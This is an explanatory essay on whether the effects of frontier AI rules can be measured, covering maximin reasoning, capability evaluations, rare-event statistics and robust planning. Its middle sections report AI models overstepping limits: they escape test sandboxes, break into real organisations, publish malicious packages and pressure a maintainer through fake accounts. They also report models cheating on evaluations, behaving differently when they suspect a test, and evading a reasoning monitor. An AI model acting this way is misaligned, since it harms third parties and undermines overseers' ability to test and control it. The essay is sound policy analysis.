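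For cases without usable probabilities, Sunstein draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin made most sense when three conditions held together: people cannot assign probabilities, they care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a limited precautionary principle. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who does not know the odds has good reason to give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of the bullet.

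Requiring approval for AI models meets these conditions only in part. The first and third may well hold, at least for the most dangerous abilities. The second is doubtful, because C guarantees 50 points but gives up as many as 50 more, and those points might represent cures for serious diseases. The case for maximin is stronger for a narrow rule, such as requiring approval only for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, if ordinary users would lose little from the restriction. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, so even his version of maximin needs a rough judgement about probability.

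Sunstein warns that eliminating a worst case can impose high costs, remove the chance of a "miracle", or create new risks whose probability is also unknown. An approval system could do all three. For example, it could delay a drug that nobody had expected AI to find, or keep a security tool from hospitals while criminals use a similar model downloaded elsewhere.

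## Can a rule's effect be measured before a model is released?

Real regulators would need measurements in place of the invented scores for Rules A to D. People who argue about frontier AI often treat three different quantities as one:

- Capability is what a model can do, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Testers can measure it before release with benchmarks and simulated targets.
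- Harm is the damage that would follow in the world. It also depends on who wants to attack, what other tools they have and how well their targets are defended. Trials with volunteers give some idea of it beforehand, but most of the evidence comes from real incidents.
- A rule's effect is the amount of harm it would prevent. Measuring it requires a comparison between what happens with the rule and what happens without it.

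Suppose a model raises the success rate of attacks on hospitals from 2 to 5 percent, and criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year. The model would cause 30 more successful attacks a year, and a rule that delayed its release by six months would prevent 15 of them. But if four out of five attackers would use a similar model from another developer instead, the delay would prevent only 3, even though the model's capability is the same.

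### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Evidence about a model's capabilities can be strong enough to act on. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported a leap in its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company gave the model to selected organisations, rather than releasing it to everyone, so that they could secure their software first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the think tank IAPS's analysis of the announcement, urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk.

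In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the outside research group Epoch AI, compared Anthropic's claim with the public evidence. It treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, because an attacker needs both. To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal, partly because they had seen scores for an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

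Epoch could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. In April, 21 organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262 percent more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more because they searched harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned.

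Tests in which models attack simulated networks come a little closer to measuring harm. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported a significant improvement on these tests. On one network, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model tested failed all 10. However, AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to the technology journalist Tom Quinn.

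Nobody measured the effect of the restriction. Anthropic's partners can count the flaws they fixed, but not the attacks that a general release would have caused. GPT-5.5 went on general release without a catastrophe, but that is only weak evidence about what would have happened, because GPT-5.5 was much worse at exploitation than the restricted model. Epoch AI thinks that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. That forecast is reasonable, and the case for the restriction rested on similar forecasts as well as on test scores. A company could act on such a forecast because it could lift the restriction whenever it liked. A regulator with the MONITOR Act's powers would have had to decide in April, two months before Epoch's review.

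### A trial with novices

Researchers can learn more about harm by watching people try to use a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent the summer of 2025 attempting laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet.

Of the novices with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, but even that difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

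This is the comparison the marginal-risk test calls for, and it suggests that high scores on biology benchmarks had exaggerated how much these models would help a novice. But so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could not show the models were safe. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for AI's contribution, calculated from the two percentages, runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points, and an increase of 6 points would nearly double the novices' success rate.

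The result also goes out of date quickly. By December 2026 the models in the trial were about 18 months old, and a trial of their successors would take months. Regulators could use such trials to check whether benchmarks generally exaggerate danger, but waiting for a new trial before every release would be impractical.

### What outside reviewers could confirm

Some developers now publish risk reports that use test results to support conclusions about harm. In August 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that act in ways their developers did not intend, was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an assessment for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or training.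 They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

This kind of reassurance weakens as models become more capable. It was also hard for the public to check. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, because of examples the company left out of the public version. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

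METR had better access when it examined the danger that AI would automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If people with extensive private data cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, an official reading a public summary has little chance of doing so.

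Outside review can still improve the evidence. In May, METR (2026) judged that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version in response.

The tests behind these reports can make a model look more capable or safer than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations, so a model may pass a difficult test by exploiting a weakness in it. A model may also behave well because it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Monitoring models after release would help to correct such errors, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026)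 found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The break-ins of 2026 offer a check on this testing because they happened during tests. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, in which its models had escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, starting with 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three cases of models breaking into real organisations.

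The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In each case, the model had to retrieve a piece of hidden data from a fictional company and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them.

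Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its report, and neither had noticed anything. Its first search had also missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found in August while gathering records for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The evidence had existed for months before a competitor's disclosure prompted anyone to look for it.

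AISI found a similar incident in its own testing in July. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

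In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" its four incidents. Testers had seen milder versions of the same behaviour. For example, Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' passwords. But Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed real and simulated elements and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

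Measurements of hacking skill would not have predicted Anthropic's incidents either. Its models mostly got in through weak passwords and other basic mistakes, not through the advanced exploits that had worried people about Mythos Preview. OpenAI's models, by contrast, needed an unknown flaw to escape.

Even with complete records, people struggled to interpret what had happened. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and added clues that the internet was real, and the model usually kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured by the research model, which stopped once it realised its target was real. But when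 researchers reran that episode, the model kept attacking most of the time, so the original outcome wasn't typical of its behaviour.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they recreated AISI's test for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that its environment isn't real.

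Regulators can use these incidents to estimate how often models break out, but the rate varies widely with the test. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, models took unauthorised actions in more than one run in five.

### The statistics of rare harm

A break-in that happens once in 23,500 runs is rare, but developers do enough runs to observe it. Catastrophes are much harder to study. Suppose developers release 300 frontier models and none causes a catastrophe. If each release has the same chance p of causing one, the chance that all 300 turn out safe is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest p that the record cannot rule out at 95 percent confidence solves this equation:

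(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

With 95 percent confidence, 300 safe releases would rule out only a chance of disaster above about 1 percent per release (p = 0.00994). Statisticians often use a shortcut called the rule of three, under which n safe trials rule out only a chance above about 3 ÷ n. Ruling out a chance of one in 10,000 per release would therefore take about 30,000 safe releases. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights ruled out only a chance of disaster above 28 percent per flight.

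The calculation also makes the record look more reassuring than it is, because it treats all releases as alike. A hundred safe releases of weak models provide little evidence about the safety of a much more capable one.

Showing that a rule reduces a rare harm is harder still. Suppose a jurisdiction without the rule has a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year, and the rule halves it to 0.5 percent. Researchers compare jurisdictions with and without the rule. They accept a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the real one. The usual approximation for the number of jurisdiction-years they need in each group is:

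n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, n is roughly 4,700. If 25 American states had the rule and 25 did not, the study would last nearly 190 years, during which about 70 disasters would happen. Even this estimate assumes that a state's rule affects disasters only in that state. A model released in California can cause harm in Texas, so the states without the rule would share in its benefits and the difference between the two groups would shrink.

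Opponents who want to show that a rule does nothing face the same arithmetic. Anyone who insists on direct evidence that a rule prevents catastrophes therefore rejects every such rule, whatever its merits. Advocates of evidence-based policy can avoid this by accepting indirect evidence, but then they have to say which kinds.

### Lessons from aviation and medicine

A rule's success in another industry is one kind of indirect evidence. Supporters of approval for AI models often cite the approval of aircraft and medicines. *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, explains why such arguments are incomplete. A good study shows that a policy worked where it was studied. To conclude that it will work elsewhere, officials also need to know that it can produce its result in the same way there, and that the conditions it depends on are present, just as striking a match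 produces a flame only if the match is dry and there is oxygen.

A policy that works in a trial can disappoint when it is adopted widely. A large randomised experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s found that pupils learned more in smaller classes. In 1996 California began cutting class sizes across the state almost all at once. The Tennessee schools had enough rooms and qualified teachers for the experiment, but California suddenly needed thousands more of both. Its schools hired inexperienced teachers and gave up space they had used for other things, and the gains were disappointing.

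Approval works for aircraft partly because engineers understand the physics, a certified design stays much the same for years, and a crash is impossible to miss. Investigators can then use the flight recorder to work out the cause. AI developers keep detailed records of what their models did, which serve some of the same purposes. But nobody has a reliable theory of how a model will behave, developers replace models within months, and the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed the intrusions.

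Drug trials work partly because thousands of patients can take the same drug, one patient's treatment seldom affects another's result, and the drug works the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. Frontier models are less reliable subjects because a rule applied to one model can affect the results for another, and a model may behave differently when it is being studied.

Approval might still work for AI. Supporters can check whether these conditions hold, and governments could create some of them. For example, an approval agency could require developers to keep complete records and search them regularly. It would have more trouble developing a theory that predicts what an untested model will do.

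### Measuring what happens often

Researchers can reply that they need not wait for catastrophes, because they can measure much more frequent outcomes, such as breaches, reported incidents and compliance. If a rule cut the yearly chance of a serious breach from 20 to 10 percent, then by the same formula they would need only about 200 jurisdiction-years in each group to detect the effect. With 25 states in each group, that would take eight years.

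American states also tend to pass similar laws at different times, which makes it possible to compare them. From 2003, they began requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had leaked. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared states before and after they adopted these laws with states that had not yet adopted them. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent on average, an effect too small to see in any one state's figures.

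Researchers have measured some effects of rules on AI, though not of the frontier laws. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found that 18 had posted one. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the other 373 were not necessarily breaking it. The study could not show whether hiring had become fairer, but it did show that employers had published very little of the information the law was meant to produce.

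Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about a month in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) measured the effect by comparing more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy began using tools to get around the block.

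That drawback appeared within two days, whereas the benefit of preventing a rare disaster might never show up in the data. A legislature that judged rules only by their measured effects would therefore tend to see the drawbacks first, and might repeal a useful rule before anyone could detect its benefits.

The effects of frontier AI laws are also harder to compare across states than those of data breach laws. Identity theft victims live in particular states, but a developer sells the same model in every state, and a handful of companies make nearly all frontier models. Researchers would do better to compare companies, such as those just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, but there are few of either.

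Incident counts are also flawed because they rise when people search harder. Between July 23 and early September, Anthropic's tally of known break-ins rose from zero to four, although all four had happened before the search began. A reporting law that worked well would probably produce a similar rise in its first years, which critics could mistake for failure. Regulators could reduce the problem by setting a fixed search method for companies and recording how many runs they examined.

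A fall in break-ins would not necessarily mean that catastrophes had become less likely, either, because frequent events are a good guide only to disasters that happen in the same way. Better containment might prevent most accidents in testing but do nothing to stop a criminal from using a released model to make a weapon.

Some safety measures can be tested directly before they become law. After its incidents, Anthropic ran the records of the three main cases through its safeguards. The filters on its publicly released Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters in one of its coding products would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it misclassified the attack as a simulation based on that reasoning. A regulator would learn from this not to rely on that monitor alone. But three cases are a small sample, and safeguards that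 stop these attacks may miss new ones.

Researchers can also randomise test runs, which they cannot do with states. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had stated clearly which systems they were allowed to attack. Testers could include such a statement in half of their runs, chosen at random. If about 21 percent of runs went wrong without it, as in AISI's exercise, testers would need only about 190 runs in each group to detect a halving of that rate. They would have to run the test in a sealed copy of the internet, where a model might behave differently than it would on the real one. Still, a state could have the results within weeks and then decide whether to require such statements.

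Researchers will have another chance to measure a rule's effect when audits begin in Illinois in 2028. The requirement will apply to every large developer at once, leaving no similar group of exempt developers for comparison, so researchers will have to compare companies' behavior before and after the audits begin. For that, they will need a record of how often companies broke their own commitments before the audits, which someone would have to start collecting now.

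## Has robust planning worked, and can it be done for AI?

Robust planners ask regulators to trust a method, and regulators need evidence for a method as much as for a rule. Water agencies and coastal engineers have used robust planning for about twenty years. Their experience shows that it can change what officials discuss and sometimes what they build, but there is much less evidence on whether it made the public better off. Researchers have made only a few early attempts to apply it to AI.

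### Three plans and what happened next

In 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the large dams on the Colorado River, published a study of whether the river could meet demand until 2060. With help from RAND, the bureau simulated its reservoirs in 23,508 futures, which combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate after 2026.

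The analysts then looked for the conditions that led to failure. Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, tended to fall below a critical level if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million a year in its driest eight-year spell. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The 15 million figure was close to the average for the previous century, so the system could fail without a dramatic change in climate.

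The study compared four packages of measures, such as conservation, reuse and desalination, but did not choose one. The bureau and the states set up working groups to study some of the options further. Meanwhile, the river stayed low, averaging between 12 and 13 million acre-feet a year from 2000 to 2022. In July 2022, Lake Mead fell to its lowest level since engineers first filled it in the 1930s. The states that rely on the lake agreed to very large cuts only in 2023, after federal officials threatened to impose their own. The analysts had identified the right danger, although the drought was already twelve years old when they published. They had shown how the system would fail, but the states still did not agree in time.

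Louisiana's 2012 coastal plan selected 109 projects from almost 400 candidates, at a cost of $50 billion over 50 years. RAND built a planning tool that compared combinations of projects by the land they would save and the flood damage they would prevent. The tool used only a few scenarios for sea level, sinking land and storms, mainly a moderate one and a less optimistic one. The results helped officials divide the money between restoring marshes and protecting towns, and the legislature approved the plan.

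One of the plan's most important projects was a channel to carry sediment from the Mississippi into the marshes south of New Orleans. Construction began in 2023, but the state cancelled the channel in July 2025, when its cost had reached about $3 billion and fishing communities opposed it. The plan's scenarios varied sea level and storms, but not whether a later governor would continue the project. A later government could easily abandon an AI law too, so analysts who test one should include futures in which a new government stops enforcing it.

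The Environment Agency published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012 to protect London from flooding. Planners tested packages of flood defences against several amounts of sea level rise, including an extreme case in which the highest water levels rose by 2.7 metres by 2100. They found that London could keep improving its existing defences and put off the choice of a new barrier for decades. After a ten-year review, the agency kept the plan but moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the existing Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. This correction was useful, but London has not yet had an extreme rise that would test the plan.

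### Robust plans against the alternatives

A few studies compare robust planning directly with other methods. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, simulated a community that gains from polluting a lake. Pollution above some unknown level triggers algae growth that may be irreversible. They compared the strategy with the highest expected value, a precautionary strategy, and strategies chosen by three criteria for robustness: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, performing acceptably across many futures, and keeping options open. The three criteria favoured similar strategies.

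An invented example shows how the approaches differ. Each tonne of pollution is worth $1 million to a town, and ruining its lake costs $200 million. Everyone agrees that 20 tonnes is safe. Optimists put the chance of ruin at 1 percent for 50 tonnes and 5 percent for 80 tonnes, while pessimists put it at 5 percent and 50 percent. The table shows expected values in millions of dollars.

| Pollution allowed | If the optimists are right | If the pessimists are right |
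|---|---|---|
| 20 tonnes | 20 | 20 |
| 50 tonnes | 48 | 40 |
| 80 tonnes | 70 | −20 |

Strict precaution allows 20 tonnes. An official who is more than about 73 percent sure the optimists are right maximises expected value by allowing 80. The minimax regret choice is 50 tonnes, which, compared with 80, is $22 million worse if the optimists are right and $60 million better if they are wrong.

Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be preferable when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options. If the town in the example could allow only 20 or 80 tonnes, minimax regret would lead it to choose 80, as the optimists would. A legislature that considers only a ban or no rule at all would likewise get little from robust planning.

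However, the study is a weak test of Robust Decision Making, because Lempert helped develop the method and the comparison used a simple simulation of a lake. It shows that robust strategies have the advantages their supporters claim when the world resembles the model.

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) tested people instead, asking them to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Some used a decision tool that presented the uncertainty as forecasts with best-estimate probabilities, and others used one that presented it as alternative scenarios. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures.

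This is experimental evidence that the presentation affects the choice, but not that it improves the choice, because no real fishery followed the advice. Paying more attention to bad futures helps people who usually neglect them, but it could mislead people who already worry too much. Legislators debating AI probably include both.

In the most ambitious comparison, Rennels and colleagues tested 100 climate policies in 100 models. Under the policy that minimised the largest regret, peak warming averaged 2.2°C above pre-industrial levels across the models and never exceeded 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations of policy and model, peak warming averaged 2.6°C but reached as high as 5°C, so the policy helped mainly by preventing the extreme outcomes.

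The result depends heavily on which models the researchers included. The largest regrets came from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth, and economists still dispute whether it does. Removing those models would weaken the case for cutting emissions so quickly, much as removing the no-warning future would weaken the case for approving AI models before release.

### The missing comparison

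None of these studies shows that organisations using robust planning get better results than similar organisations that don't. A fair trial would give comparable agencies the same decision, have some use robust planning and others a forecast, and follow them for decades. Nobody appears to have run one. The agencies that choose robust planning are probably also richer and more worried than the rest, so simply comparing their records would be misleading.

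The evidence is thin even for scenario planning, a related but older and simpler method that companies have used for decades. By 1981, 38 percent of the thousand largest American companies said they used it. Phadnis et al. (2017) searched the literature for experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement and found only three, all with students. Two of them tested its effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions.

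Researchers could learn more quickly by testing each method on old decisions, using only the data available at the time, and comparing its advice with what happened. In the Colorado study, for instance, the average climate projection showed the river's flow falling by about 9 percent over 50 years, to between 13 and 14 million acre-feet. A planner who relied on that figure would have prepared for more water than the river was already carrying. One case proves little, but fifty would be informative if someone other than the methods' inventors chose them.

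### Sorting crises on three axes

The most developed attempt at robust planning for AI concerns emergencies. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (August 2026) looked for government capabilities that would help in many kinds of AI crisis, without ranking the crises by likelihood. They see Britain's experience with pandemics as a warning. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

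The pilot covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyber attacks that use AI. For each kind, Mengesha and colleagues chose three features with two possible values each. In a cyber crisis, the features are whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the capability, and whether the AI acts on its own or a human approves its actions. They plan to have one scenario for each of the eight combinations, so a complete library would hold 32 scenarios, slightly more than the pilot has.

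This procedure prevents planners from filling the list with whatever worries them most. When American officials drew up a national list of emergency capabilities in the 2000s, 12 of their 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism. Someone still chooses the features, so the procedure doesn't remove bias, but it makes the choice visible. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, the team took the most severe one, which skews the library towards disasters.

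The team then defined 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed model. For each capability in each scenario, raters answer yes or no to whether the crisis calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

Five decision rules turn these ratings into priorities. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

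| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No regret | is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do no harm | is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst case | passes the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

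Most of the rules gave nearly the same ranking. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under almost all of them. If that result holds, a government could start on those capabilities before it has decided how cautious to be. The exception was the "Decisive only" rule, under which mobilising institutions passed in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model passed in 32 percent, the highest share.

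The agreement is less surprising than it looks, because four of the five rules require a capability to be at least partly effective, and the fifth, which requires more, gave a different order. The rules also don't make capabilities compete for a budget, so a government can improve its coordination and its ability to contain a model at the same time. In the comparison of Rules A to D, by contrast, the measures gave different results because each rule gave up something that another provided.

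The results are also very preliminary. The team itself did the rating and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. It says it considers the specific ranking tentative. Completing the whole table for 28 scenarios would require up to 9,100 judgements from a single rater. Language models could make some of these, but the team wants to check them against experts first.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with most of them might still fail. This finding would matter for regulation if larger studies confirmed it. Reporting laws such as SB 53 rely on somebody being able to act on a report, and the pilot offers a way to check whether anyone can. It does not test the laws or show when a government should start building the capabilities it lacks.

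### A race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, presents a mathematical model of a different problem. Two countries are trying to build AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each can develop it at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. If either accelerates, both face added harm, c, from accidents, misuse or conflict. The country that gets there first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x of winning, which is less than half.

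Both countries will accelerate, whatever the other does, if:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20 and x is 30 percent, the left side is 16. At a shared cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, so both do, and each can expect 50 instead of the 60 it would get if both held back. At a shared cost of 25, neither gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is stable. But each country still wants to accelerate if it expects the other to, so they need a way to check on each other.

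Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with smaller returns before the final breakthrough. Restraint is easier to sustain in such a race if the breakthrough is unlikely in any one round and the normal pace brings better returns in the meantime. With the figures above and a cost of 10, restraint would require the normal pace to bring 6 more per round if the breakthrough had a 50 percent chance of arriving each round, but only about 0.7 more if the chance were 10 percent.

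A legislator can learn from the relationships in this model without trusting its numbers. The model shows that a rule slowing only one country might fail, depending on how much a head start is worth compared with the shared danger. But the countries choose only a speed, and the model includes no disclosure duty, approval requirement or audit. It also assumes that both countries have the same information and payoffs. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that relaxing such assumptions could change the countries' strategies.

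### Policies simulated by language models

Other researchers use language models to simulate a policy's effects. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) studied three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. They had a language model rewrite short stories about each harm as if a set of policies were in force. A model they had matched to ordinary people's ratings then scored how severe and widespread the harm was. They searched for the best combinations with a procedure modelled on evolution, because the 31 measures against political manipulation alone can be combined in more than two billion ways.

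The best combination depended on what the researchers valued. When they counted only the reduction in harm, the search selected 11 measures on average and lowered severity by 1.76 points on a five-point scale. When they gave equal weight to harm, cost and public support, it usually selected a single measure, which lowered severity by 1.28 points, about half a point less.

These points measure perceived harm, as Barnett and colleagues stress. The method also has trouble detecting a useless policy, because the language model writes a story in which the policy exists and reduces the harm to some degree. A rule that companies ignored might score well. The method seems suitable for finding ideas worth studying, which is the use Barnett and colleagues propose.

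*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is more useful as a test because it compares simulations with the historical record. It collects 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents on AI and asks language models to predict which would pass, whom they would affect and whether each group would gain or lose. The test cases date from 2024 or later.

The results are mixed. Predictions of whether a measure would pass were 80 percent accurate when based on the bill's text, averaged over measures that passed and measures that failed. Accuracy was 86 percent when predictions used only where the bill came from, and 89 percent when they used the text and earlier events. Role-play by separate AI agents, one for each group, predicted who would gain or lose less accurately than a single model that considered everyone together. The agents scored 0.65 out of 1, or 0.70 after three rounds of discussion,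 while the single model scored 0.77.

Anyone who plans to use such agents to test a treaty should also worry that an analyst could change the result by changing the instructions. None of 77 simulated coalitions included both American and Chinese participants. When the researchers told the agents to form coalitions that included both, 37 of 72 did.

Le and colleagues have also saved 68 predictions about pending measures and plan to score them after the current Congress ends in January 2027. But even a perfect score would not show that a rule reduces harm. A model could correctly predict that an approval law would pass and hurt developers without showing whether the law would stop an attack. Another paper's title, *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026), is a reasonable response to work at this stage.

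### Has anyone tested a regulation?

Two proposals come closer to robust planning as water agencies practise it, but neither includes a finished model. Max Reddel, in *Rebooting AI Governance*, suggests simulating governments, companies, civil society groups and users as agents with their own aims and rules of behaviour. A computer would search tens of thousands of scenarios for policies that work in most of them. Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, proposes software or a consultancy to help think tanks do this kind of work. Drescher's examples include a blockade of Taiwan, where the best response would depend on what had happened to the chip factories and how other governments had prepared.

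| Work | What it compares | Does it test a binding rule for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues | Government capabilities in a crisis | No, it tests preparedness |
| Abraham and colleagues | Two countries' choices of speed | No |
| Barnett and colleagues | Combinations of measures against harms in the media | No, and it scores perceived harm |
| Le and colleagues | Predictions about real policies | Only whether it passes and whom it affects |
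| Reddel and Drescher | Nothing yet | No, they propose models |

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit is a partial exception, but it rests on a theorem about one idealised developer. None of these projects has tested the MONITOR Act or SB 53 against many different futures, as the Bureau of Reclamation did with its reservoirs.

### What a model of an approval rule would contain

A first version could be quite small and still cover the four headings that Robust Decision Making starts from. If the lever is approval before release, the measure is money saved or lost, and the rule prevents harm only by blocking models, one inequality can represent the relationships. Compared with free release, approval is worthwhile in a given future if:

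d × t × (1 − s) × H > m × V

The left side is the harm that approval prevents for each new model. Here d is the chance that the model is dangerous, t is the chance that tests catch it, s is the share of the harm that would happen anyway through another model, and H is the damage. The right side is the value lost to delay, where m is the length of the review in months and V is the value lost each month. The table gives invented low and high values for the four uncertainties on the left.

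| Uncertainty | Low | High | What could narrow the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| d, chance that a model is dangerous | 0.5% | 5% | Incident records and outside reviews |
| t, chance that tests catch it | 30% | 90% | Trials on models with deliberately hidden abilities |
| s, share of harm that happens anyway | 20% | 80% | How quickly rivals and open models catch up |
| H, damage | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | Past cyberattacks and epidemics |

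Four uncertainties with two values each make 16 futures. If a review takes two months and costs $1 billion a month, approval is worthwhile in 6 of them. These include all four futures in which dangerous models are common and the damage is large. In the other two, tests are good, few attackers have a substitute, and either dangerous models are common or the damage is large, but not both.

Analysts can now ask what would improve the rule. Cutting the review to one month makes approval worthwhile in 8 futures. Better tests also help: approval is worthwhile in 4 of the 8 futures with good tests, but in only 2 of the 8 with poor ones. These counts are not probabilities, but legislators can use them to see which assumptions the rule depends on, and opponents can use them to decide which assumptions to challenge.

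A usable model would need several things that this one leaves out. It would need to include how developers respond to the rule, perhaps by making their AI systems safer, hiding problems or launching abroad. The work of Le and colleagues could help identify who would respond, and the RAND game could represent a foreign rival. The model would also need the other policy tools, such as disclosure and audits, and it should let the values change over time.

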